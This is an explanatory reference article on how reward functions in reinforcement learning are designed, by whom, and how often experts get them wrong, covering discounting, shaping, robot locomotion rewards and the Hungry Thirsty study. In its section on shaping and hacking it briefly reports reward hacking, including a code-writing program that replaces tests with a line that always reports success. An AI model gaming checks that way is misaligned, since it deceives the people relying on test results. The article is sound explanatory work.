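# Who designs reward functions in reinforcement learning, and how the work is divided between people and algorithms

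## What a reward function is and what designing one involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, chess and poker, to cool data centres and to train language models. In each case somebody had to supply the rule, because a learning algorithm will maximise whatever numbers it receives and cannot check whether the rule is sensible.

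### States, actions and return

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the square a robot occupies on a grid or the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and training changes the policy. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, the actions and the transitions between states, while the task designer has to craft the reward.

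The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much as the next one. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task with no natural end. For example, a reward of r on every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ). The environment and the policy usually both involve chance, so algorithms search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many runs.

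The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead consequences matter. Knox calculates this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* for a driving program that acts ten times a second. With γ = 0.9, a reward 2.2 seconds in the future counts for only a tenth of its value. That delay rises to 23 seconds with γ = 0.99 and nearly four minutes with γ = 0.999. Even at 0.99, which many people would think is close to 1, a collision one minute ahead has almost no influence on what the program learns to do now.

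### The task metric and the reward

The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about. Sometimes the reward can be the task metric itself. If a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its probability of winning. If a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step until it gets out, its return is the negative of the number of steps it took. Knox recommends rewards of this kind because a person can understand what the return means.

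Driving has no ready-made number to use as a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that make a drive good or bad, including progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer has to combine all of these into one number, and the combination is easy to get wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0. The crash therefore scores higher, although any person would prefer the parked car.

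Rewards also differ from the task metric to make learning easier. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, as when a robot receives 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before. An agent that starts out moving at random may never reach the goal, in which case every attempt gets the same reward. A dense reward gives information at most steps. Yu and colleagues describe the usual replacement for a sparse reward, which is minus the distance between the current state and the goal. They also cite a simulated walking task whose hand-made reward adds terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort.

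Dense rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to get wrong. Knox considers a grid on which each move towards the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. The return is then the number of moves towards the goal, so a policy that repeatedly steps away and comes back earns a higher return than one that reaches the goal.

### A reward that pays for waiting

The error can be small. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charging dock, which ends the run. To help the robot find the dock, the designer adds a reward of 0.02 for every step it spends on the square beside the dock. The robot is standing on that square, and the discount factor is 0.99.

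Docking at once gives a return of 1, while waiting for ever gives 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Waiting for n steps and then docking gives 2 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1.01 for one step and about 1.63 for a hundred. The return keeps rising towards 2 with each further step, so the best policy never docks.

Whether the robot does better by waiting or docking depends on the total discounted reward from each. The designer who chose 0.02 presumably compared it only with 1, which made it look harmless. At this discount factor, waiting is the better choice whenever its reward exceeds 0.01 a step. With γ = 0.9, the same 0.02 adds up to only 0.2, so the robot docks. With no discounting, any positive reward for waiting adds up without limit.

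### Shaping and hacking

The 0.02 is an example of reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make learning faster. Knox and colleagues describe the agent's reward in such cases as the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward, though they concede that the two are hard to separate when nobody has written down the true objective. By their reading, 13 of 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving shaped the reward, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. They warn that shaping can visibly speed up learning while also causing an unseen drop in the best performance the agent can reach.

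One form of shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the square beside the dock has a potential of 0.5 and everything else, including the end of the run, has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the square now gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the hint remains. Each step of waiting there gives 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005, which adds up to −0.5 over an endless wait after discounting. Docking gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The difference between docking and waiting forever is exactly 1, as it was without the hint. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make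 a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Knox notes that even adding the same constant to the reward at every step can do this if some runs last longer than others.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast an algorithm finds it. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) starts from the fact that many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, but some lead there sooner. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potentials sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but made the results much less sensitive to how large the designer made the added terms.

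Reward hacking is earning high reward without doing the intended task. The robot that waits beside its dock is a simple example, in which the reward function worked as written. The same is true of two examples in *Reward Function Design*. In the game *Coast Runners*, a boat reached a high score in a way its designers did not want. When a reward for writing code gives points for passing tests, a program can score highly by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

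### Five steps

Knox states that no best practices for designing rewards exist yet, and sketches four steps: choose the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combine them in a formula with adjustable weights, tune the weights until the formula ranks outcomes as the designer would, and evaluate. The five steps below are this reference's own, divided at the points where the work can pass from one person to another or from a person to an algorithm.

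1. Deciding what counts as success. For a car this means choosing among the many attributes of a good drive, and also choosing whose view of them counts, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may weigh them differently. The result is a task metric.

2. Turning it into a computable signal. The reward has to come from something that sensors or software can measure. Knox advises looking for a quantity per step that adds up to the outcome over the whole run, as −1 per step adds up to the time taken. Some outcomes that people value defeat this step because the system cannot measure them.

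3. Adjusting terms and weights. Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is right. But a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Few people would accept one crash in ten drives, so the penalty is too small, and nothing in the ranking of the three outcomes would have revealed it.

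4. Testing it on trained behaviour. Someone trains a policy on the reward and measures the result with the task metric. The return alone will not do. For the robot at its dock, the return would climb towards 2 while the number of arrivals fell to zero.

5. Approving or revising it. Someone decides that the behaviour is good enough, or goes back to an earlier step. Knox's sketch allows for going back at any point but has no place for approval, which in an organisation may fall to a person who wrote none of the reward.

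Practitioners who go round from the fifth step to the third until the behaviour looks right are doing trial-and-error design.

### Where rewards come from

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argued in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that a well-made reward need not be a faithful copy of the designer's goal. They observed that the theory of reinforcement learning does not address where rewards come from, whereas in animals evolution built in the rewards that helped their ancestors to reproduce. Their framework follows the same arrangement. A fitness function F scores the whole history h of an agent's life, and a separate reward function r drives the agent's learning during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness, E[F(h)], for a given agent across a given range of environments. In an engineered system, F corresponds to the designer's task metric, and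 r is whatever reward function serves that metric best.

They tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. A computer tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best of them gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though thirst was not part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because agents ate too seldom when the reward for not being thirsty was too high.

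In a second experiment, food sat in boxes that the agent had to open, and in one version no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes. Agents trained on it were already in the habit of opening boxes when food appeared, while agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then. Of the five steps, the researchers did the first two, by fixing the fitness function and the set of candidate rewards, and exhaustive search did the third and fourth.

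An agent can do better at the designer's goal when its reward differs from that goal. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) traced this benefit to the agent's limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors for worms it could not see from a distance, and the designer's reward was 1 per worm. An agent planning on that reward alone ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, while one moving at random ate 0.006. A bonus for actions it had not tried recently raised the planning agent's rate to 0.0745. An agent that could keep track of where it had already looked reached 0.115. In a related experiment, the worm was visible and the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. A separate reward no longer helped once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, the most the task ever required.

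These worlds are very small, and in the worm experiments people chose the bonus because they could see what the agent lacked. The findings still conflict somewhat with the standard textbook advice, quoted by Knox and colleagues, to reward what one wants achieved and not one's idea of how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write an unshaped reward first and keep any shaping in a separate function. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, treat the designer's objective as fixed and the agent's reward as a choice, which their algorithm adjusts while the agent runs. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both approaches need the designer's goal to be separate from the training reward in order to judge that reward.

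How people and algorithms divide the five steps depends on where the reward comes from. It may come from code that an engineer writes by hand, a reward model fitted to human judgements, a grader that scores a language model's answers (often with a rubric), or a function that another algorithm writes or finds by search.

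## Who writes reward functions by hand in research and industry

In academic robotics, the small team that trains a robot usually writes its reward function too. The team decides what counts as good walking or a good grasp, writes the code, adjusts the weight of each reward term, watches the trained robot and decides when to stop. Published lists of terms suggest that most teams take terms from an earlier paper, a simulator or a benchmark and change the weights to suit their own robot. Robotics companies work similarly, but in other fields people from a different profession often set the goal.

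A robotics reward is by convention a short program that reads the state of a simulator and returns a number, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. That state can include things a real robot cannot easily sense, such as the exact force under each foot. The engineer can use this information because the reward is used only during training. This makes the second of the five steps, turning success into a computable signal, much easier in simulation than on hardware. The third step remains slow because somebody has to retune the function for each task, mostly by trial and error.

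### Nineteen terms for a four-legged robot

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. Dowdy is a PhD student at the University of Louisville, and Chagas Vaz is on the faculty there. Their paper does not specify which of them wrote the reward code. The reward at each step is the sum of 19 terms, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

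| Term | What it measures | Weight | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Closeness to the commanded forward and sideways speed | 5 | Following the command |
| Angular velocity | Closeness to the commanded turning speed | 5 | Following the command |
| Gait | Which feet touch the ground together and which alternate | 10 | A natural walking rhythm |
| Feet air time | Time each foot spends in the air beyond 0.175 s | 5 | Stepping instead of shuffling |
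| Foot clearance | Foot height compared with 0.08 m | 5 | Lifting the feet high enough |
| Action smoothness | Change in the motor command since the last step | −1.5 | Avoiding jerky movement |
| Air time variance | Differences in air time between the feet | −1 | Even steps |
| Base motion | Rolling and pitching of the trunk | −2 | A steady trunk |
| Base orientation | Tilt of the trunk | −5 | A level trunk |
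| Foot slippage | Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | −1 | Firm footing |
| Foot force | Square of the force on each foot | −0.00002 | Soft landings and less damage |
| Joint torque | Effort of the motors | −0.0005 | Saving effort |
| Joint acceleration | Sudden changes in joint speed | −0.0002 | Smooth movement |
| Joint velocity | Speed of the joints | −0.015 | Avoiding needless movement |
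| Joint deviation | Distance from the normal standing pose | −0.75 | A normal posture |
| Joint position limit | Joints at the end of their range | −100 | Safety |
| Joint velocity limit | Joints at their top speed | −10 | Safety |
| Thigh contact | Thighs touching something | −10 | Stability |
| Calf contact | Calves touching something | −1 | Not scraping the ground |

The paper explains about half of these terms, and the purposes of the others can be inferred from their formulas. The first two measure whether the robot goes where it is told, and the rest describe how it should move.

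A term with a small weight can still matter, because the terms have different units. Four feet that each press down with 30 newtons incur a penalty of 4 × 30² × 0.00002 = 0.07 per step, while a single foot that lands with 200 newtons incurs a penalty of 0.8. The small weight offsets the large numbers that come from squaring a force, and the squaring penalizes one hard landing far more than steady standing.

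The designer also chooses the shape of each term. The linear velocity term is 5 × exp(−error), so the reward is 5 for a perfect match, about 3 for an error of half a metre per second, and about 1.8 for an error of one metre per second. Getting closer to the command always increases the reward, and the same improvement adds more when the error is already small. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which trains legged robots to copy movements, divides the error by a scale σ before taking the exponential. The designer then chooses a weight for each term, which sets its maximum reward, and a σ, which sets how much error to tolerate. An error equal to σ reduces the reward to 37% of its maximum.

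The gait term multiplies six timing scores, so if any one of them is close to zero, the robot gets almost none of the term's reward of 10.

### How the weights were set

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose several reward weights in response to problems they had seen in earlier robots' training. Some policies had driven a joint to the end of its range for a single step, so the researchers added a penalty of 100 for each such step, equal to the reward for 20 steps of perfect speed tracking. Other policies made the robot scrape its calves along the ground when walking backwards, and the contact penalties stopped this. The researchers also set the weights for smoothness and posture higher than other groups had, which improved performance at high speed. They describe no systematic search over weights.

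This is the trial-and-error loop between the third and fifth steps, and it is practical because simulation takes little compute. A training run with 4,096 simulated robots took about three hours on one graphics card, so a researcher could try a new set of weights several times a day.

For the fourth step, the researchers tested the policy on a real Go1 instead of relying on the return. They measured how well the robot followed a changing speed command and kicked it three times with increasing force. It followed the command about as well as the manufacturer's controller did and stayed on its feet after every kick. These tests measure the task metric but do not show which of the 19 terms were necessary, because the paper does not report training runs with individual terms removed.

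### Inherited terms

Most of the terms in the Go1 reward closely resemble those used to train Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) sort Spot's 16 reward terms into task, style and regularisation (penalties that keep the movements modest and smooth). Fourteen have a counterpart in the Go1 reward. Both teams used Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation, which includes the Spot training environment. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz do not cite the Spot paper, so the overlap is only circumstantial evidence of copying. The five Go1 terms without a counterpart are the two joint limits, the two contact penalties and the foot force, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz explain each as a matter of safety, stability or protecting the hardware. They seem to have started with a standard list and added a term for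 each problem they met.

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many of the same terms for a miniature humanoid, with different weights. The gait weight is 0.75 instead of 10, and the target foot height is 4 centimetres instead of 8. The printed formula for foot height sums over four feet, although the humanoid has two, so the formula probably came from a four-legged robot. The penalty for a tilted trunk is −5 on both robots, and also on a humanoid from the company Menlo, which credits open-source projects as a strong influence on its reward.

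Researchers can reuse reward weights as well as reward terms. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trained one system on eight four-legged robots and kept the reward weights from each robot's existing configuration. Weights that work well for one robot may not produce rewards of similar size to another's. Here the sizes differed so much that the system learned almost nothing until the researchers put the rewards on a common scale.

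Researchers routinely inherit reward functions from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing methods, and it often comes with a reward function for each task, so its creators have already done the first three steps for everyone who uses it. Researchers testing a new learning algorithm have good reason to leave those rewards alone, because changing them would spoil the comparison with earlier results. They also inherit any mistakes in the rewards. Lee and colleagues used 12 tasks from ManiSkill, a benchmark for robot arms, and 4 from HumanoidBench. In one of the humanoid tasks, the robot should walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target, but training on a human-designed reward did not produce the gentle push.

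Published formulas don't always show exactly what the code computes. The foot-clearance formula in the Go1 paper has no absolute value, so taken literally it gives more reward the lower the feet are, the opposite of its stated purpose. The code presumably uses the absolute value of the difference. Knox and colleagues had the same problem when they reviewed rewards for self-driving cars, and usually had to write to the researchers to find out exactly what a reward function contained.

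### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

None of the 19 terms has the form of potential-based shaping, the method of Ng, Harada and Russell that adds the discounted change in potential, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward for each move. The proof of its guarantee, that the best policy stays the same, is a matter of adding up. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards, with the usual discounting, come to

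[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, so the total for a run of T moves is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a run that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, provided the potentials stay within bounds.

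The remainder depends only on the run's starting state. It shifts every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount, so a policy that was best before is still best.

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) suggests minus the distance to the target object as a potential for a robot arm. If the arm starts 0.40 metres away and there is no discounting, going straight to the object earns 0.40 in added reward. If the arm moves to 0.30 metres, drifts back to 0.35 and then reaches the object, it earns 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.35, which is also 0.40, so it gains nothing extra by moving away and coming back.

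The final potential is easy to get wrong. If the designer sets it from the arm's last position when an attempt fails, the total depends on where and when the attempt ended, and the guarantee no longer holds.

For a walking robot, the designer often does not want this guarantee. A robot can follow a speed command by trotting, hopping or shuffling, and most of the terms in the table exist to make one of these score better than the others. A potential-based version of the air-time term might help the robot discover stepping sooner but could not make stepping preferable to shuffling. The designer has to decide whether a good gait is part of the goal or only a means of reaching it. If it is part of the goal, it belongs in the reward itself, and potential-based shaping does not apply.

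### Reward authors in robotics companies

Several organisations shared the work on the Spot project. Boston Dynamics makes the robot and gave researchers direct access to its motors. Miller, Yu, Brauckmann and Farshidian, of the RAI Institute in Massachusetts, tried to make it run as fast as possible. NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* credits these four with the training environment, which contains the reward code, though neither document says who wrote which part. NVIDIA distributes the environment and invites users to add their own reward functions.

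Miller and colleagues tuned Spot's simulator with an evolutionary search, an algorithm that tries many settings and keeps the best. It adjusted eight physical quantities, such as the friction in the joints, to make the simulated robot move like the real one. The researchers then made minor changes to the reward weights themselves and trained again. Spot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for its standard controller. Most of the improvement probably came from the better simulator, since the reward hardly changed.

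Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, reached a similar conclusion. Digit walked well in simulation but slid around on a real floor. In the company's *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* (2024), chief technology officer Pras Velagapudi says engineers can respond to such problems by adding a reward that discourages the unwanted behavior or by finding out why the simulation was wrong. He compares the added rewards to duct tape, because they pile up and obscure the original objective. The company spent six months correcting how its simulator handled the robot's toes, and replaced many specific rewards with a few covering things like energy use and symmetry. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures that separate the effect of the simpler reward from that of the better simulator.

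Amazon's robotics research group also prefers rewards with few terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report that humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms, while theirs has fewer than ten. They reward following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and staying upright, and penalise things such as crossed feet, extreme poses and sudden changes of command. With fewer terms, a team has fewer weights to tune and can test many settings quickly. The policies ran on two models of real humanoid robot.

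Amazon's designers specified more than the number of reward terms suggests, because other parts of their design contain some of the knowledge that other teams put into the reward. A run ends if the torso touches the ground. One command in five is to stand still, so the robot learns to stand without a special reward for it. The penalties start low, and a program uses a rule that people wrote to increase their weights during training as the robot learns to stay up for longer.

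The group took parts of its reward from earlier work too. For copying human movements, it used the reward from a project called BeyondMimic. The group's foot-height term appears in MuJoCo Playground, a 2025 set of simulated robot tasks that two of the six Amazon researchers, Sferrazza and Abbeel, helped create.

### Control, games and recommendation

The goal and the code can also come from different people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied this arrangement by asking 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions on behalf of somebody else, such as a domain expert. In such a case, the expert sets the goal and the practitioner has to work out which function matches it.

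In fusion research, Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. A designer specified targets for the plasma's current, position and shape, and the reward measured how closely a simulated plasma met them. The team included machine-learning researchers from DeepMind and plasma physicists from the Swiss Plasma Center. Designing the reward drew on both fields, because choosing a worthwhile plasma shape depends on physics and combining a dozen errors into one number that an algorithm can learn from is a machine-learning problem.

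*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony, 2022) describes a program that beat champion players of the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Progress along the track was easy to reward, but sportsmanship was harder because racing's rules about fair contact depend on a steward's judgement. The researchers wrote penalties for several kinds of collision and a bonus for overtaking, and had to balance them so that the program raced hard without ramming opponents.

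Cooling a building has a much simpler measure of success. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane aimed to reduce energy use while keeping the system within its operating limits. They reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. Most of the reward signal comes from an electricity meter, and the operating limits are the difficult part to specify.

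In a recommender system, engineers calculate the reward from data that users generate. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes such a system for YouTube, which uses records of what people clicked on and watched. The engineers decide which of these actions count and for how much, and users have no say in the formula.

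### Hobbyists and students

AWS DeepRacer, a model racing car from Amazon's cloud-computing business, let hobbyists write the reward function. Amazon supplied the car, the simulator, the learning algorithm and some sample rewards. Participants wrote a short Python function that took inputs such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the track and returned a number. Race organisers set the task metric, usually lap time. One sample function gave a higher reward for staying near the centre line. This was a hint about how to drive that a fast driver would often ignore, since the quickest way round a bend usually cuts across the track.

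University courses divide the work in a similar way, with teachers choosing the task. In Politehnica Bucharest's *Lab 8*, students receive a working simulator and a four-legged robot called Pupper whose reward functions all return zero. They practise the second step by writing the terms that make it walk. In Stanford CS123's *Lab 4*, the terms for Pupper already exist, and students practise the third step by tuning them.

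## How experts write reward functions and how often they get them wrong

Most practitioners write reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error.

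Respondents could give several answers to each question. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, and 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn. Only ten had started by specifying a performance objective for the task. To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance metric, and two scored example runs. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward and closed it. More often, the agent had stopped improving too early. In response, 13 respondents changed the reward and 11 changed the learning algorithm or its settings.

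The survey covers how experts usually write reward functions, but not whether those functions are correct. To measure correctness, the researchers ran an experiment on a task with a known answer.

### Thirty participants and four numbers

The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a modified version of the food-and-water grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto used, and each run lasts 200 steps. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Eating prevents hunger for one step. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step, and the agent can relieve it only by drinking at the water.

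The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function is four numbers, in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. In this form, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. All the available algorithms could learn from it, so a participant could have entered those four numbers as a correct reward function.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. To count as experts, they had to have done research on or with reinforcement learning, or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents, and could watch the task metric on a graph as each agent learned. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if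 their agent was among the ten best.

Twenty-nine of the 30 participants (97%) shaped the reward, although the task didn't require it. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted function in all 12 possible layouts of food and water, and compared its score on the task metric with that of the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. A function failed if its policy scored lower in even one layout. Twenty-five participants passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible.

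The layout changed at random with every new agent, so a participant who trained four agents saw at most four of the 12 layouts. Many of the errors would not have shown up in the layouts a participant saw.

With 30 people, sampling error alone gives the 53% a range of roughly 36% to 70%. The rate also depended on grid size. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid. Eight people failed in each group. A professional with weeks to spend might do better than a student with an hour, but professionals rarely get a task with four numbers to choose and a ready-made task metric.

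### Why participant P25's agent never eats

One participant, whom the study calls P25, submitted the function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

| State | Task metric | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, although the rewards look reasonable. The best state has the highest reward, the worst has the lowest, and the agent gets some credit for having drunk, which it must do before it can eat.

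A rough calculation without discounting shows why. In one layout, the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that drinks at every step is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 a step. Walking towards the food also earns 0.3 a step, but only until thirst returns, so the walk earns at most as much as drinking.

Suppose the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. With a 10% chance of thirst at each step, it can eat for nine steps on average, earning 1 each time. On the next step it is fed but thirsty and earns −0.35. It then has to walk nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −1 a step. From arriving at the food to returning to the water, it earns

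9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 = −0.35

over 19 steps. Drinking for the same 19 steps would have earned 19 × 0.3 = 5.7.

That case also requires the agent to walk nine steps without getting thirsty, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Otherwise the agent has to turn back without eating and loses 1 at each step on the way. Drinking forever therefore earns a higher return, even though it scores zero on the task metric.

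Replacing 0.3 with 0 would not have been enough in this layout, because the visit to the food would still earn a negative total reward. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty was probably meant to push the agent towards food and water, but the agent can avoid it by staying at the water and incurs it all the way back if it goes out to eat. Another participant, P5, pointed out this effect before changing the reward.

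P23 also understood the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives that state 0.5. When the food is nine steps away, a successful visit earns 9 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 9.05 over 19 steps, while drinking for the same 19 steps earns 9.5. When the food is three steps away, the visit earns 9.35 over 13 steps and drinking earns 6.5. The researchers likewise found that the function is right when food and water are in neighbouring corners and wrong when they are in opposite ones.

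### Scoring states and ignoring accumulation

Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud, then sorted their statements into themes. Most participants (83%) set the rewards by asking how good it was to be in each state. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, then chose rewards to match that ranking.

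A learning algorithm maximises the return, so the time an agent can spend in each state matters as much as the state's own reward. A mildly good state that the agent can stay in for 200 steps may be worth more than an excellent one that it can reach only occasionally and with some loss of reward. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. The researchers concluded that neglecting these factors was the main cause of the invalid reward functions. They cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found that people without expertise make a similar mistake when they train an agent by giving it feedback.

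The explanation fits the cases above, but it rests on the researchers' reading of what people said. It is also incomplete, because if 25 people scored states this way and only 16 submitted invalid functions, at least nine of the 25 submitted valid ones. Scoring states can produce a valid function if the numbers happen to add up correctly, but a person who works this way cannot tell whether they do.

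The finding supports inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than an exact statement of it.

### Reward overfitting

A reward function can encode the task correctly and still work badly when the learning algorithm changes. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if an alternative does worse in the settings the designer tested but better across a wider range of settings. The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches the data used to build it but fails on new data.

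To see how much the settings matter, the researchers built reward functions for Hungry Thirsty from nine values between −1 and 1. After removing those that obviously reward the agent for staying at the water, they had 5,196. They trained agents on every one with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state, and varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the estimates. Deep reinforcement learning takes minutes per agent, so to compare algorithms they used only 107 functions, all written by participants.

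For each setting, the researchers ranked the functions by the task metric. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation (τ) |
|---|---|---|
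| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are widely used deep learning algorithms. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.07 agree on only 53 or 54 of every hundred pairs, ignoring ties, compared with 50 by chance. A designer who knew which of two reward functions was better at one discount factor would know almost nothing about which was better at the other discount factor.

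Some reward functions performed very differently when the discount factor changed. The researchers retrained agents on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] another 1,000 times. During training, the agents were fed on about 47 of every 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on about six with 0.99.

The correlations probably exaggerate the problem, because each rank came from only ten training runs and random variation pushes correlations towards zero. The function that ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In longer tests, it beat the original top-ranked function at 0.8 and did at least as well as the one at 0.5. So at least one reward function worked well at all three discount factors, although it did clearly worse than the best alternative at the higher learning rate. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the task metric itself, without any shaping.

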